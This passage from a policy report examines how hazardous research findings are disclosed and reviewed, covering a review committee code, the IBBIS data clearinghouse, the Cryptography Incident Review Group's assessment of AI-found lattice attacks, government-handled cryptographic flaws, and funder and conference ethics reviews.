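4. The members sign a public log entry that gives the chosen level, the type of material withheld and the date for reconsidering the decision. The prompts themselves stay private.
5. Anyone who thinks the restriction is too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the date has passed can challenge the decision. A second committee then reviews it, and at least half of its members must be new to the case.

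The requirements increase with the importance of the claim. If a company used the research to justify releasing a model to the public, Navaie would require a permanent board with recorded minutes, similar to an institutional review board.

This is a good defense against the use of safety as a pretext. Outsiders would know that the team had withheld something, who had approved the decision and when to ask again, instead of having to rely on a company's announcement, as they did with GPT-2. The named reviewers would also have their reputations to consider, and critics could appeal, which would be more effective than complaining on social media.

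The committee is less independent than it could be, though. The lead researcher helps judge the request, and up to half of the appeal committee may have taken part in the original decision. In a company, the internal safety team can replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but the company must still name an external reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risks.

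The procedure also does little to stop researchers who want to publish something dangerous, because they could post their prompts online without the committee's permission. Adopting the code is voluntary, though Navaie hopes that journals, funders and laboratories will treat it as a mark of rigor, as medical journals treat the registration of clinical trials. When the code's scoring system was tested on eight published papers, agreement was fairly high, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This supports the scoring system but does not show whether a committee would make good decisions about hazardous material.

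### A working clearinghouse for protein-design data

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, already acts as a clearinghouse by controlling access to the sensitive material behind Microsoft's 2025 *Science* paper on disguised toxins.

According to Microsoft, researchers apply to IBBIS by stating their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The authors decided what to withhold, but neither they nor the journal has to judge every applicant.

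IBBIS is willing to hold the details and choose who receives them, a role the biosecurity board could not find an organization to fill in 2012. Defenders who need the data can apply to see it, so the journal did not have to either print everything or withhold the data from everyone. A committee outside the company examines the requests, which avoids a weakness of Liang and colleagues' plan.

The committee's task is much smaller than overseeing a whole field, however. The authors volunteered their material, and the committee has no authority over another team that repeats the experiments and publishes the results. The applicants' needs are also fairly easy to assess, since a company that screens DNA orders has an obvious use for the data, whereas a request to study a general-purpose model could come from almost any kind of researcher.

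Other groups want to extend controlled access from data to AI tools. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a system for the nonprofit NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. As *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarizes it, riskier tools would have stricter access controls. Such a system would cover software that someone could use to design new toxins, as well as the results of earlier experiments.

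Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), all from Google DeepMind, suggest something similar in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* for AI systems that carry out sensitive research largely by themselves. After strict identity checks, trusted universities and government institutions would use the systems through a monitored online service, which would cut off anyone who showed dangerous intent. Tomašev and colleagues consider computing power the best point of control because these systems need so much of it. Controlling access this way would give the companies and governments that own large data centers considerable influence over who can do the research.

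### Leaks, delay and the costs of withholding

A clearinghouse collects dangerous material in one place, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Even a list of its contents could be useful to them. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal to screen biology papers, warns that screening could point less sophisticated attackers to a "curated list" of subjects that experts consider dangerous. Rejected papers might also accumulate at whichever outlet still accepted them. The proposal describes these risks as manageable and smaller than the benefits of screening.

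As a precaution, the authors could store the data themselves while the clearinghouse decides which applicants should receive it. A thief who broke into the clearinghouse would then find descriptions of the hazards but not the data. This works only if the authors have good security and keep maintaining the data, which a university team may not do after its grant ends.

Public logs like Navaie's also create an attention hazard, because they can show attackers which work is dangerous. A board could instead publish yearly totals of the material it withheld, along with its reasons. That would reveal less to attackers, but critics could no longer challenge individual decisions.

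Delay is a serious objection to review boards in AI because another group may soon publish the same result. The bird flu researchers planned to pause for 60 days but did not formally end their pause for a year. The two Brown students released their copy of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced the original. A board that took a year would often finish its review after the result was public.

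A deadline could limit the delay. For instance, authors might be free to publish if a board did not object within two weeks, the time that NeurIPS gives ethics reviewers for most of their reports. But the hardest cases take longest to assess, so they would be the most likely to pass without a decision. A board with a single specialty, like the Cryptography Incident Review Group, may be faster because it does not have to find new experts for each case.

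Withholding information can also increase risk. When scientists discovered a new botulinum toxin, they asked to keep its genetic sequence out of public databases. According to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the journal agreed, arguing that publishing the sequence before countermeasures were available would be irresponsible. But *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that this well-intentioned decision may have increased the risk. Other laboratories cannot easily develop or check a defense against a toxin without access to its sequence, so a clearinghouse has to give defenders access quickly.

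### Capture, liability and national reach

Large companies could gain too much influence over an AI board because they employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models. The Partnership on AI noted that many authors and peer reviewers work in corporate laboratories and that some academics hold a second job at a technology company. A board that excluded all of these researchers would lack expertise, but if it included them, they might approve their employers' excuses for secrecy or help delay a competitor's release.

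As a compromise, company experts could answer questions and join discussions without voting, as federal agencies do on the biosecurity board. The US government took a related precaution in 2013, when it moved the final review of certain bird flu proposals to a level above the agency that would fund them. Epstein explains that this was meant to reduce conflicts of interest. An AI board would likewise need funding from outside the companies whose work it reviewed, or at least a budget that those companies could not cut after an unwelcome decision.

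Liability could discourage people from serving on a board. Victims might blame the members for approving a paper that criminals then used, and authors might blame them for lost credit or business if they blocked a harmless result. Navaie wants reviewers to sign their decisions to encourage care, but the committee procedure includes no insurance or legal protection for them. Volunteers might therefore restrict anything doubtful or refuse to take part. A board that only gives advice should face less legal risk than one whose decisions are final, since authors and publishers would remain responsible for what they do. A government could also protect members who act in good faith, though the protection might not apply in other countries.

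The biosecurity board's national reach was a problem even when it had only two papers to consider, and AI researchers are spread across many more countries. The Partnership on AI thought other countries would need their own boards. These boards would have to agree with one another. Otherwise, an author in a country with a strict board could ask a coauthor elsewhere to publish the paper. An international board could avoid this, but governments might not trust it with findings they consider important for their security.

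Secrecy could also damage cooperation between countries. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, classifying biological research could undermine the international treaty that bans biological weapons, because other countries might wonder what a government was hiding. The World Health Organization gave scientists from several countries a forum to discuss the bird flu papers, but it did not take on distributing the redacted details.

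A nonprofit clearinghouse like IBBIS can avoid some of these difficulties. It does not need legal power over foreign researchers, because anyone who wants the withheld material has to accept its conditions. This control lasts only until someone else reproduces the material or an approved user leaks it.

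## The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Twenty-one cryptographers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in November 2026. AI systems had begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography, which protects bank logins, private messages and much else online, and the group offered to advise on how to disclose such findings. Its first assessment covered results that Anthropic was about to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI took other, more sensitive findings to the US government.

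### HAWK and the question it left open

An earlier finding concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the schemes now in use, and HAWK's designers meant it to withstand one. The design team included Leo Ducas and drew on researchers at Leiden and a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). In May 2026, HAWK became one of nine candidates in the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency (The Hacker News, 2026).

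Experts had examined HAWK for two years. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers provided as a practice target, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and small keys were part of HAWK's appeal. The attack relied partly on one of Ducas's own techniques, as Straznickas and Weis (2026) explain in Anthropic's paper.

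Anthropic told the scheme's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it in July, when it also went to NIST's public mailing list. The US government and some companies had received advance copies. Coordinated disclosure was easy in this case because Anthropic knew whom to tell and nobody had yet deployed the scheme.

Anthropic recognized that a later case might be harder, such as a model finding a weakness in a system people already relied on. It thought academics, governments and companies would have to work out together how researchers should respond.

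It was also short of people who could check the results. In a second project, Mythos took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack worked.

### Two weeks in November

On November 16, Anthropic shared new results with several cryptographers in CIRG. The results concerned lattices, the type of mathematics behind HAWK and several of NIST's new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The most prominent result was a new attack that would run on a future quantum computer and targets problems related to two of those standards.

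By November 28, rumors of major discoveries at AI companies had reached the newspapers. One was that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could let attackers recover private keys for RSA, one of the main systems for encrypting internet traffic. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat.

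The next day Steve Weis, a coauthor of the HAWK paper, posted the group's name and web address on X. The post had 5.6 million views by the following morning, according to *Anthropic 工程师密码学相关帖子吸引 500 多万人围观* (杨, 2026). The website listed the group's members and linked to a "forthcoming statement" on an unnamed subject. Weis said that the group was independent of Anthropic and that the post was not an announcement, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the group, said some of the speculation was exaggerated and some of it was wrong.

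CIRG became public on November 29, at the height of the rumors, and published its first assessment the next day, when Anthropic released the papers. The assessment was reassuring, but launching without it was a poor start for a group that offers advice on communication.

### Members, remit and powers

CIRG says its purpose is to review advances in cryptanalysis (the study of how to break codes) and help people deal with them. It advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with those affected, and plan for systems to recover.

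Fourteen of the 21 original members list an affiliation with an American university, and others work in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. Four list a company, such as IBM or the venture capital firm a16z. None lists Anthropic, OpenAI or an institution in China. The members serve in a personal capacity, so their employers are not responsible for the group's advice.

The group claims no power to stop or delay a publication. Its website had no information about funding, how it chooses members or cases, or what a member should do about a conflict of interest. The group may fill some of these gaps as it develops. The gap on conflicts of interest already matters, because several members specialize in lattice cryptography and were judging an attack on lattice-based systems. But excluding them would have removed the people best able to understand the attack.

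Anthropic's role also limited how independent the first review could be. The company decided which results to share, with whom and when. CIRG could have criticized the papers publicly, but it could not have examined anything that Anthropic withheld.

### What the group advised

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack did not endanger NIST's current standards. The attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computation, though they are also far out of reach. The result matters for theory because it shows that enlarging the standards in a certain way would increase security more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon but did not know whether it would ever become practical.

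Publishing the attack is reasonable even though others will probably improve it. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run it, and much of the world is about to adopt these standards. If the standards have a serious flaw, cryptographers need to find it before adoption is complete.

The more immediate danger was that people would misunderstand the papers. An organization that read of a weakness in the new standards might decide to keep its old encryption, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. CIRG therefore advised organizations to continue the change. It also recommended that they:

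- use the highest security level that each application can support
- consider combining schemes that depend on different mathematics
- design systems so that they can replace one scheme quickly

The group urged NIST and other standards bodies to approve a wider variety of schemes, even if some were less efficient. It released this advice with the papers, so journalists and companies had an expert interpretation from the first day. The members had used AI models themselves to improve the attack and estimate its cost, which probably helped them finish within two weeks.

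CIRG also asked AI laboratories to work with cryptographers and to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are useful evidence because users have more reason to rely on a cipher if a capable model has spent weeks on it and found nothing. At present outsiders have to take such results on trust. For example, CIRG could only report Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers.

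However, complete openness about failures could create an attention hazard. If a laboratory regularly listed the systems its models had failed to break, readers might infer that its models had broken a system missing from the list. That would draw attention to any weakness the laboratory was still keeping secret.

### Weaknesses reported to the government

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. They found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

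The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and kept their methods and the exact discovery dates secret. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The public first heard of the discoveries on December 2, when NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, issued a statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, NSA urged operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including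 Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the advice. Paoletto pointed out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that officials did not name the affected systems.

Outsiders immediately tried to identify them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that NSA had told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to protect websites. According to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read this guidance as a sign that somebody might have broken 256-bit elliptic curves, a common group of systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected these reactions and British officials' confirmation that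 an undisclosed discovery existed.

NIST did little to settle the matter. Its December 3 statement named no affected algorithm and seemed to deal only with the lattice papers, as Soghoian (2026) observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, wrote that academic cryptographers were largely silent about the secret findings. Soghoian's understanding was that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and could lose their access if they spoke.

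The joint statement of December 5 supplied some of the missing information, mainly that the flaws do not affect the post-quantum standards. The next day, Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the whole disclosure "messy and confusing". Neither the companies nor the government had yet said which standards were affected or whether the flaws weakened or broke them.

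### How the two routes compare

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Several CIRG members | The US government and some companies |
| Time from first report to public notice | 14 days | Unknown, because the companies withheld the dates |
| What the public received | Papers and an expert assessment | A warning, and advice to change systems |
| Who was left out | Most cryptographers and users, for two weeks | Most independent experts and users, with no end date |

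The findings were not equally dangerous, so comparing them is not a fair test of the two routes. The lattice attack posed no near-term threat, and CIRG had no apparent reason to recommend withholding it. The group has not yet shown publicly how it would handle a finding that attackers could use. Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention the group in their joint statement, so it is unclear whether any of its members have seen the secret weaknesses.

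Both routes gave experts a chance to judge the danger. The NSA employs many mathematicians and may understand the weaknesses better than any outside group. But CIRG published an estimate that other cryptographers could check, while the government asked the public to accept its assessment without evidence.

The government has a stronger claim than CIRG to act for the public. It answers to voters, can give orders to its own agencies, and can reach the operators of power grids and banks. CIRG's members chose themselves, and their influence depends on their reputations.

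Sharing these findings with the NSA is problematic, however, because it could also use them to spy. Soghoian says that cryptographers widely mistrust the agency, and asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian argues that the process favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to be involved in these decisions.

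There are good reasons to withhold the details, because knowing which system has a flaw could tell a capable attacker where to look, and a strong AI model might make the remaining work quick. Secrecy may gain some time but probably won't provide permanent safety, since two companies have already made such discoveries separately and others may follow. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

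The vague warning had drawbacks too. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) described experts trying to calm people the next day. Soghoian worried that panic would lead organizations to replace their encryption too quickly and cause failures in important systems. The warning also didn't hide everything, because outsiders could find clues about the affected systems in NSA's guidance.

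Combining the two routes might have worked better. The government could have let a few CIRG members examine the weaknesses in confidence and publish an estimate of how practical an attack would be, without naming the system. Users would then have had an opinion from somebody other than the NSA and the companies that made the discoveries. The members would have needed the freedom to disagree publicly with the official assessment, and the government might not have accepted that condition.

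### Why cryptographers were ready

Relatively few people can assess an attack on lattice cryptography, and many of them know each other's work. They also measure an attack's danger in the same way, by the number of operations it needs, so they can often agree on how serious it is even if they disagree about what to publish. AI researchers have no comparable measure for a method that imitates voices or plans a cyberattack.

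Cryptographers are also used to others attacking their designs. NIST holds public competitions so that experts can find flaws in a scheme before anyone relies on it. In an earlier round, experts broke one candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. A flaw in a candidate such as HAWK is therefore not very embarrassing for its designers. A company would have more to lose from a similar flaw in its main product.

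The most important advantage was that a remedy already existed. NIST had approved post-quantum standards, and President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up their adoption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that operators of national security systems already faced a January 1 deadline under an NSA plan. Because people can replace an encryption system without knowing what is wrong with it, officials could tell them what to do without revealing the weakness.

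Even this remedy is slow and incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and other organizations may take longer. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied.

Few AI methods meet all these conditions. Microsoft's protein-design findings came fairly close, because they involved a small group of experts and better DNA screening offered a partial remedy. But if someone published a general method for finding software flaws or writing persuasive falsehoods, people would have no equivalent of the post-quantum standards to switch to.

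A specialized group can also miss a hazard that begins in another field. In October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in theoretical computer science about how hard certain problems are. Researchers have since used the result to develop slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, as CIRG noted in its assessment. These attacks run on ordinary computers and are separate from Anthropic's. OpenAI's paper was not about breaking codes, so even if CIRG had existed in October, OpenAI might not have thought to consult it.

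## Funding conditions, early review and shared records

Researchers can ignore CIRG and most of the proposed review bodies, which control nothing researchers need. But academics depend on funders for grants and on conferences for publications. Several proposals would use this dependence to make researchers consider risks earlier, or to stop an ethical concern from being lost when a paper is submitted to another conference.

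### Grants that depend on a risk review

At Stanford University, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) holds back certain grants until the applicants have completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process, which they designed and ran:

1. Applicants attach a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks to society, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. They propose principles for reducing these risks and explain how their project will apply them.
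2. HAI judges the academic merit of all the proposals and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
3. Two faculty members with different expertise read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The whole panel discusses the most worrying cases.
4. The panel clears some projects and asks the other teams to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI decides whether to release the money.

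One team planned to develop sensors that would measure stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that employers or repressive governments could use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team's reply covered data protection but not what should happen once a company sold the technology. The panel accepted the project after the team agreed to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. A funder can therefore influence what researchers publish before they have any results, although this team agreed only to add information to its papers, not to restrict the release of its method.

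### Results of the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six teams seeking large grants and ten of those seeking seed grants to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 seed grants, panelists raised an issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

Applicants discussed dual use in ten of the 35 seed-grant statements, and panelists raised it in eight cases. At NeurIPS in 2023, reviewers flagged only 0.6% of papers for inappropriate applications and impact. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that asking every team about misuse uncovers more concerns than waiting for reviewers to notice them.

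Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those who had not had to respond to the panel would do so only if required. Four of the 16 grantees interviewed could name a concrete change. One engineering team was considering reorganizing its whole project around privacy.

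These results are encouraging, but they rely on grantees' self-reports. If the review influenced none of the projects whose teams did not respond, the share of projects it influenced would fall from 58% to about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues did not know how the researchers had approached ethics beforehand, and a few researchers had chosen this grant program because of the review. The evaluation also came too early to show whether teams kept their promises or whether anyone misused their work.

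Some applicants soon began making their projects look safer by naming a risk and then arguing that it was unlikely, so the panel began requiring them to explain how they would reduce it. Applicants can also list mostly risks that are easy to manage. In a British trial, nanoscience researchers had to submit a register of risks with their grant applications, and Prunkl and colleagues report that most concentrated on relatively minor ones, such as laboratory safety. At Stanford, 14 of the 35 statements discussed matters for an institutional review board, such as consent, probably because applicants confused the two kinds of review.

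The review takes up a lot of faculty time. Bernstein and colleagues thought expanding it to 100 or 400 proposals would require staff or junior researchers to screen them first, which might halve the number faculty had to read.

### Stanford's condition in 2025 and 2026

The review continued after its trial. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants, reports that the panel has worked with more than 70 proposals. The instructions now list common risks, including dual use, and give an example of how to reduce each, as many of the interviewed grantees had wanted. If a team and the panel cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

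HAI's calls for proposals in 2025 and 2026 both list the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. The 2026 call offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, or less than $2 million in total. Recipients must submit a final report after the project ends, but they do not have to say in it whether they kept their ethical commitments. HAI could hold back a last installment of the grant until a team showed that it had followed its plan for releasing code or models.

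The condition applies only to Stanford researchers who want seed grants from Stanford HAI, which has awarded about $16 million in them since its founding. The NIH's 1976 rules on recombinant DNA had much more force because the NIH was the main US funder of biomedical research. Bernstein and colleagues answer the objection that the ethics review threatens academic freedom by pointing out that researchers who dislike it can look for another funder. This reply is reasonable, but it also means that the condition is not a binding norm.

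### What larger funders require

A national or international funder would be harder to avoid. The European Union's Horizon 2020 program funded research in all fields, and its ethics review covered dual use and misuse. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, about 5% of proposals for individual fellowships needed a further ethics check. The rate was about twice as high for training networks and for grants from the European Research Council, which funds high-risk projects. The study had no evidence on whether the different procedures led to different outcomes.

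Many funders also ask applicants about their project's effects on society. Prunkl and colleagues point out that the wording usually emphasizes public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harms. Stanford avoids this problem by asking about harms separately, and the panel can then raise any that the applicants left out.

Large funders also have to consider how much review researchers and committees can handle. Germany has advisory committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. The DFG, the country's main research funder, warns against giving these committees too many new tasks and against letting complex paperwork paralyze research.

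Sahoo and colleagues want funders to make grants conditional on enforceable safeguards against military misuse. Their proposed veto would apply only when a project crossed a threshold defined in advance, and researchers could appeal. Funders could set publication conditions in the same way. For example, a funder might require a team studying software flaws to get outside advice before releasing a tool that attacked systems without human help. The team would know the condition before accepting the money, but it could still disagree with the funder about whether its tool had crossed the threshold.

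### Disclosing an earlier ethics flag

Authors often take a rejected paper to another conference, where nobody may know that a reviewer flagged an ethical concern. Nishi and colleagues traced resubmitted ICLR papers and found that most still used the methods and procedures that reviewers had criticized. They therefore propose that conferences require authors to disclose earlier flags.

Under the proposal, authors would confidentially tell the new conference what kind of concern the flag raised, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. The conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to assess the concern. It would not have to follow the earlier verdict, and the paper's technical reviewers would not see the earlier review, its scores or the previous conference's name. These limits would protect authors from mistaken flags, which were common at NeurIPS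 in 2022.

The extra work would be moderate. Nishi and colleagues confirmed later versions of about 18% of all flagged ICLR papers. At that rate, the 1,100 papers flagged in 2026 would lead to roughly 200 resubmissions. If each ethics reviewer took five papers, as at NeurIPS, the conferences would need about 40 reviewers in total. The true number would be higher because Nishi and colleagues could not trace every paper.

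Dishonest authors could leave out the flag. NeurIPS keeps its flags confidential, so another conference cannot check. ICLR's flags are public, but if a paper has a new title, abstract and coauthors, a conference might have to compare papers by hand to recognize it. Conferences could keep a shared confidential register of flags and withdraw papers whose authors had lied, but a leak would show attackers which papers had worried reviewers.

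The rule would not affect anyone who gave up on conferences after the first rejection. It would also come too late to limit the spread of a method already on arXiv.

### Review before experiments are finished

Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require an early ethics submission before they consider the full paper. Reviewers could then question a team's data collection and experimental design while the team can still change them.

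Experience at security conferences suggests that few researchers would use voluntary early review. Three of the junior researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted to consult an ethics committee earlier, but at least four senior researchers thought the committees lacked the capacity. Two senior researchers recalled an advice service that closed because few people were interested. One reason was that researchers who most need advice may not realize that their work raises ethical questions.

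A compulsory version would reach those authors but would create a lot of work for reviewers. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, and many projects never become papers, so the number of early submissions could be even larger. Conferences could require early review only for projects at higher risk levels, of the kind the Partnership on AI proposed, but nobody has defined those levels. Authors would also have to show unpublished ideas to reviewers who might be their rivals.

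Teams could evade the requirement by describing their plans vaguely or by submitting them after finishing the experiments. Honest teams would also leave out ideas they had not had yet. The toxic-molecule exercise, for example, began during preparations for a talk, so an early submission about the drug-design software would probably not have mentioned it.

Alexandra Dirksen and colleagues at Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany have proposed a network of "Federated Ethics Boards" that would review projects before experiments begin. According to the university's *Responsible research* (2025), a researcher would submit a plan to a central office, which would assign it at random to a panel with suitable expertise. The panel would help improve the plan and then issue a certificate for the researcher to show to conferences and funders. The network would record some of its decisions in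 a public database.

The proposal would help researchers whose own institutions have no suitable board. Random assignment would also stop them from choosing a lenient panel, and a conference could check a certificate much more easily than repeat the review. But the proposal mainly concerns personal data and research participants, so the boards would need a wider remit to deal with misuse. Board members would also have to spend time on other institutions' projects. A team could obtain a certificate for a cautious plan and then do something riskier, unless someone compared the finished paper with the plan.

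A certificate has little effect unless a funder or conference requires it. The first task for now is to build the network. CISPA, a German cybersecurity research center, is looking for other ethics boards to work with in the Helmholtz Association, the research organization it belongs to.

### A shared policy for security conferences

The four leading security conferences each have a different ethics policy. Hantke and colleagues propose a shared policy and a steering body to maintain it. The body would also advise on difficult projects at the design stage, but each conference would still decide on its own papers.

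They had also asked their 20 interviewees about a single ethics committee for all four conferences. Interviewees rated the idea 4 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them to ignore practical difficulties. Even supporters doubted that enough people could work to several conferences' deadlines, and one asked who would pay for the committee and be accountable for it. Some suggested a joint body for general principles as a compromise.

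Adding outside ethics experts to the committees was more popular, at 4.6. Hantke and colleagues also recommend that committees check random samples of unflagged papers, which would catch some problems that technical reviewers miss. They suggest publishing anonymized accounts of rejections to show authors where the limits are. These accounts could provide the precedents that confidential reviews do not, if editors removed details useful to an attacker.

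As a first step, Hantke and colleagues have set up a public wiki that lists existing policies and has a place to discuss new ones. The wiki costs little, but it depends on volunteers and has no authority over the conferences.

A shared policy would make it harder for authors to avoid one conference's rules by submitting to another. They could still submit to a conference that hadn't adopted the policy, or write an ethics section that met the shared requirements without changing their plans. One interviewee hoped that less prestigious conferences would eventually copy the rules.

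### The same model at a university and at a company

In the first year of Stanford's review, one team proposed AI models that analyze satellite and other remote-sensing images for environmental purposes. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian states might use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that these states already had the resources to collect the necessary training data. A funding condition would not apply to a company that built a similar model with its own money and announced it on its blog.

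| Measure | University team | Company team |
|---|---|---|
| Funding condition | Must complete the review to receive the grant | Has no grant to lose |
| Early ethics submission | Must submit its plan if it wants a conference paper | Can publish without a conference |
| Federated board | Needs a certificate if its funder or conference requires one | Can apply but has no need to |
| Disclosure of earlier flags | Must report a flag when it resubmits | Has no flag if it never submitted a paper |
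| Shared conference policy | Meets the same rules at each participating conference | Is unaffected by the rules |

In the real case, the panel noticed that the team was relying on an assumption about the data that states would prefer to use. It pointed out that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it, suggested studying how people in each region were already being monitored, and then cleared the project without requiring a reply. If the other measures existed, the team would face further checks before publication, but any of these could be just as lenient.

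The company could avoid all five measures. If some of its researchers wanted a conference paper for their careers, the conference could review it. But the company could still release the model if the conference rejected the paper.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies attach a similar review to something they control, such as permission to hire staff or interns for a project. Since 2013, Microsoft has had a research ethics program that considers effects on communities as well as on the people studied. An internal review can begin earlier than most outside checks and examine confidential work. But the company's managers can overrule or abolish it, particularly if a competitor is about to release a similar model.
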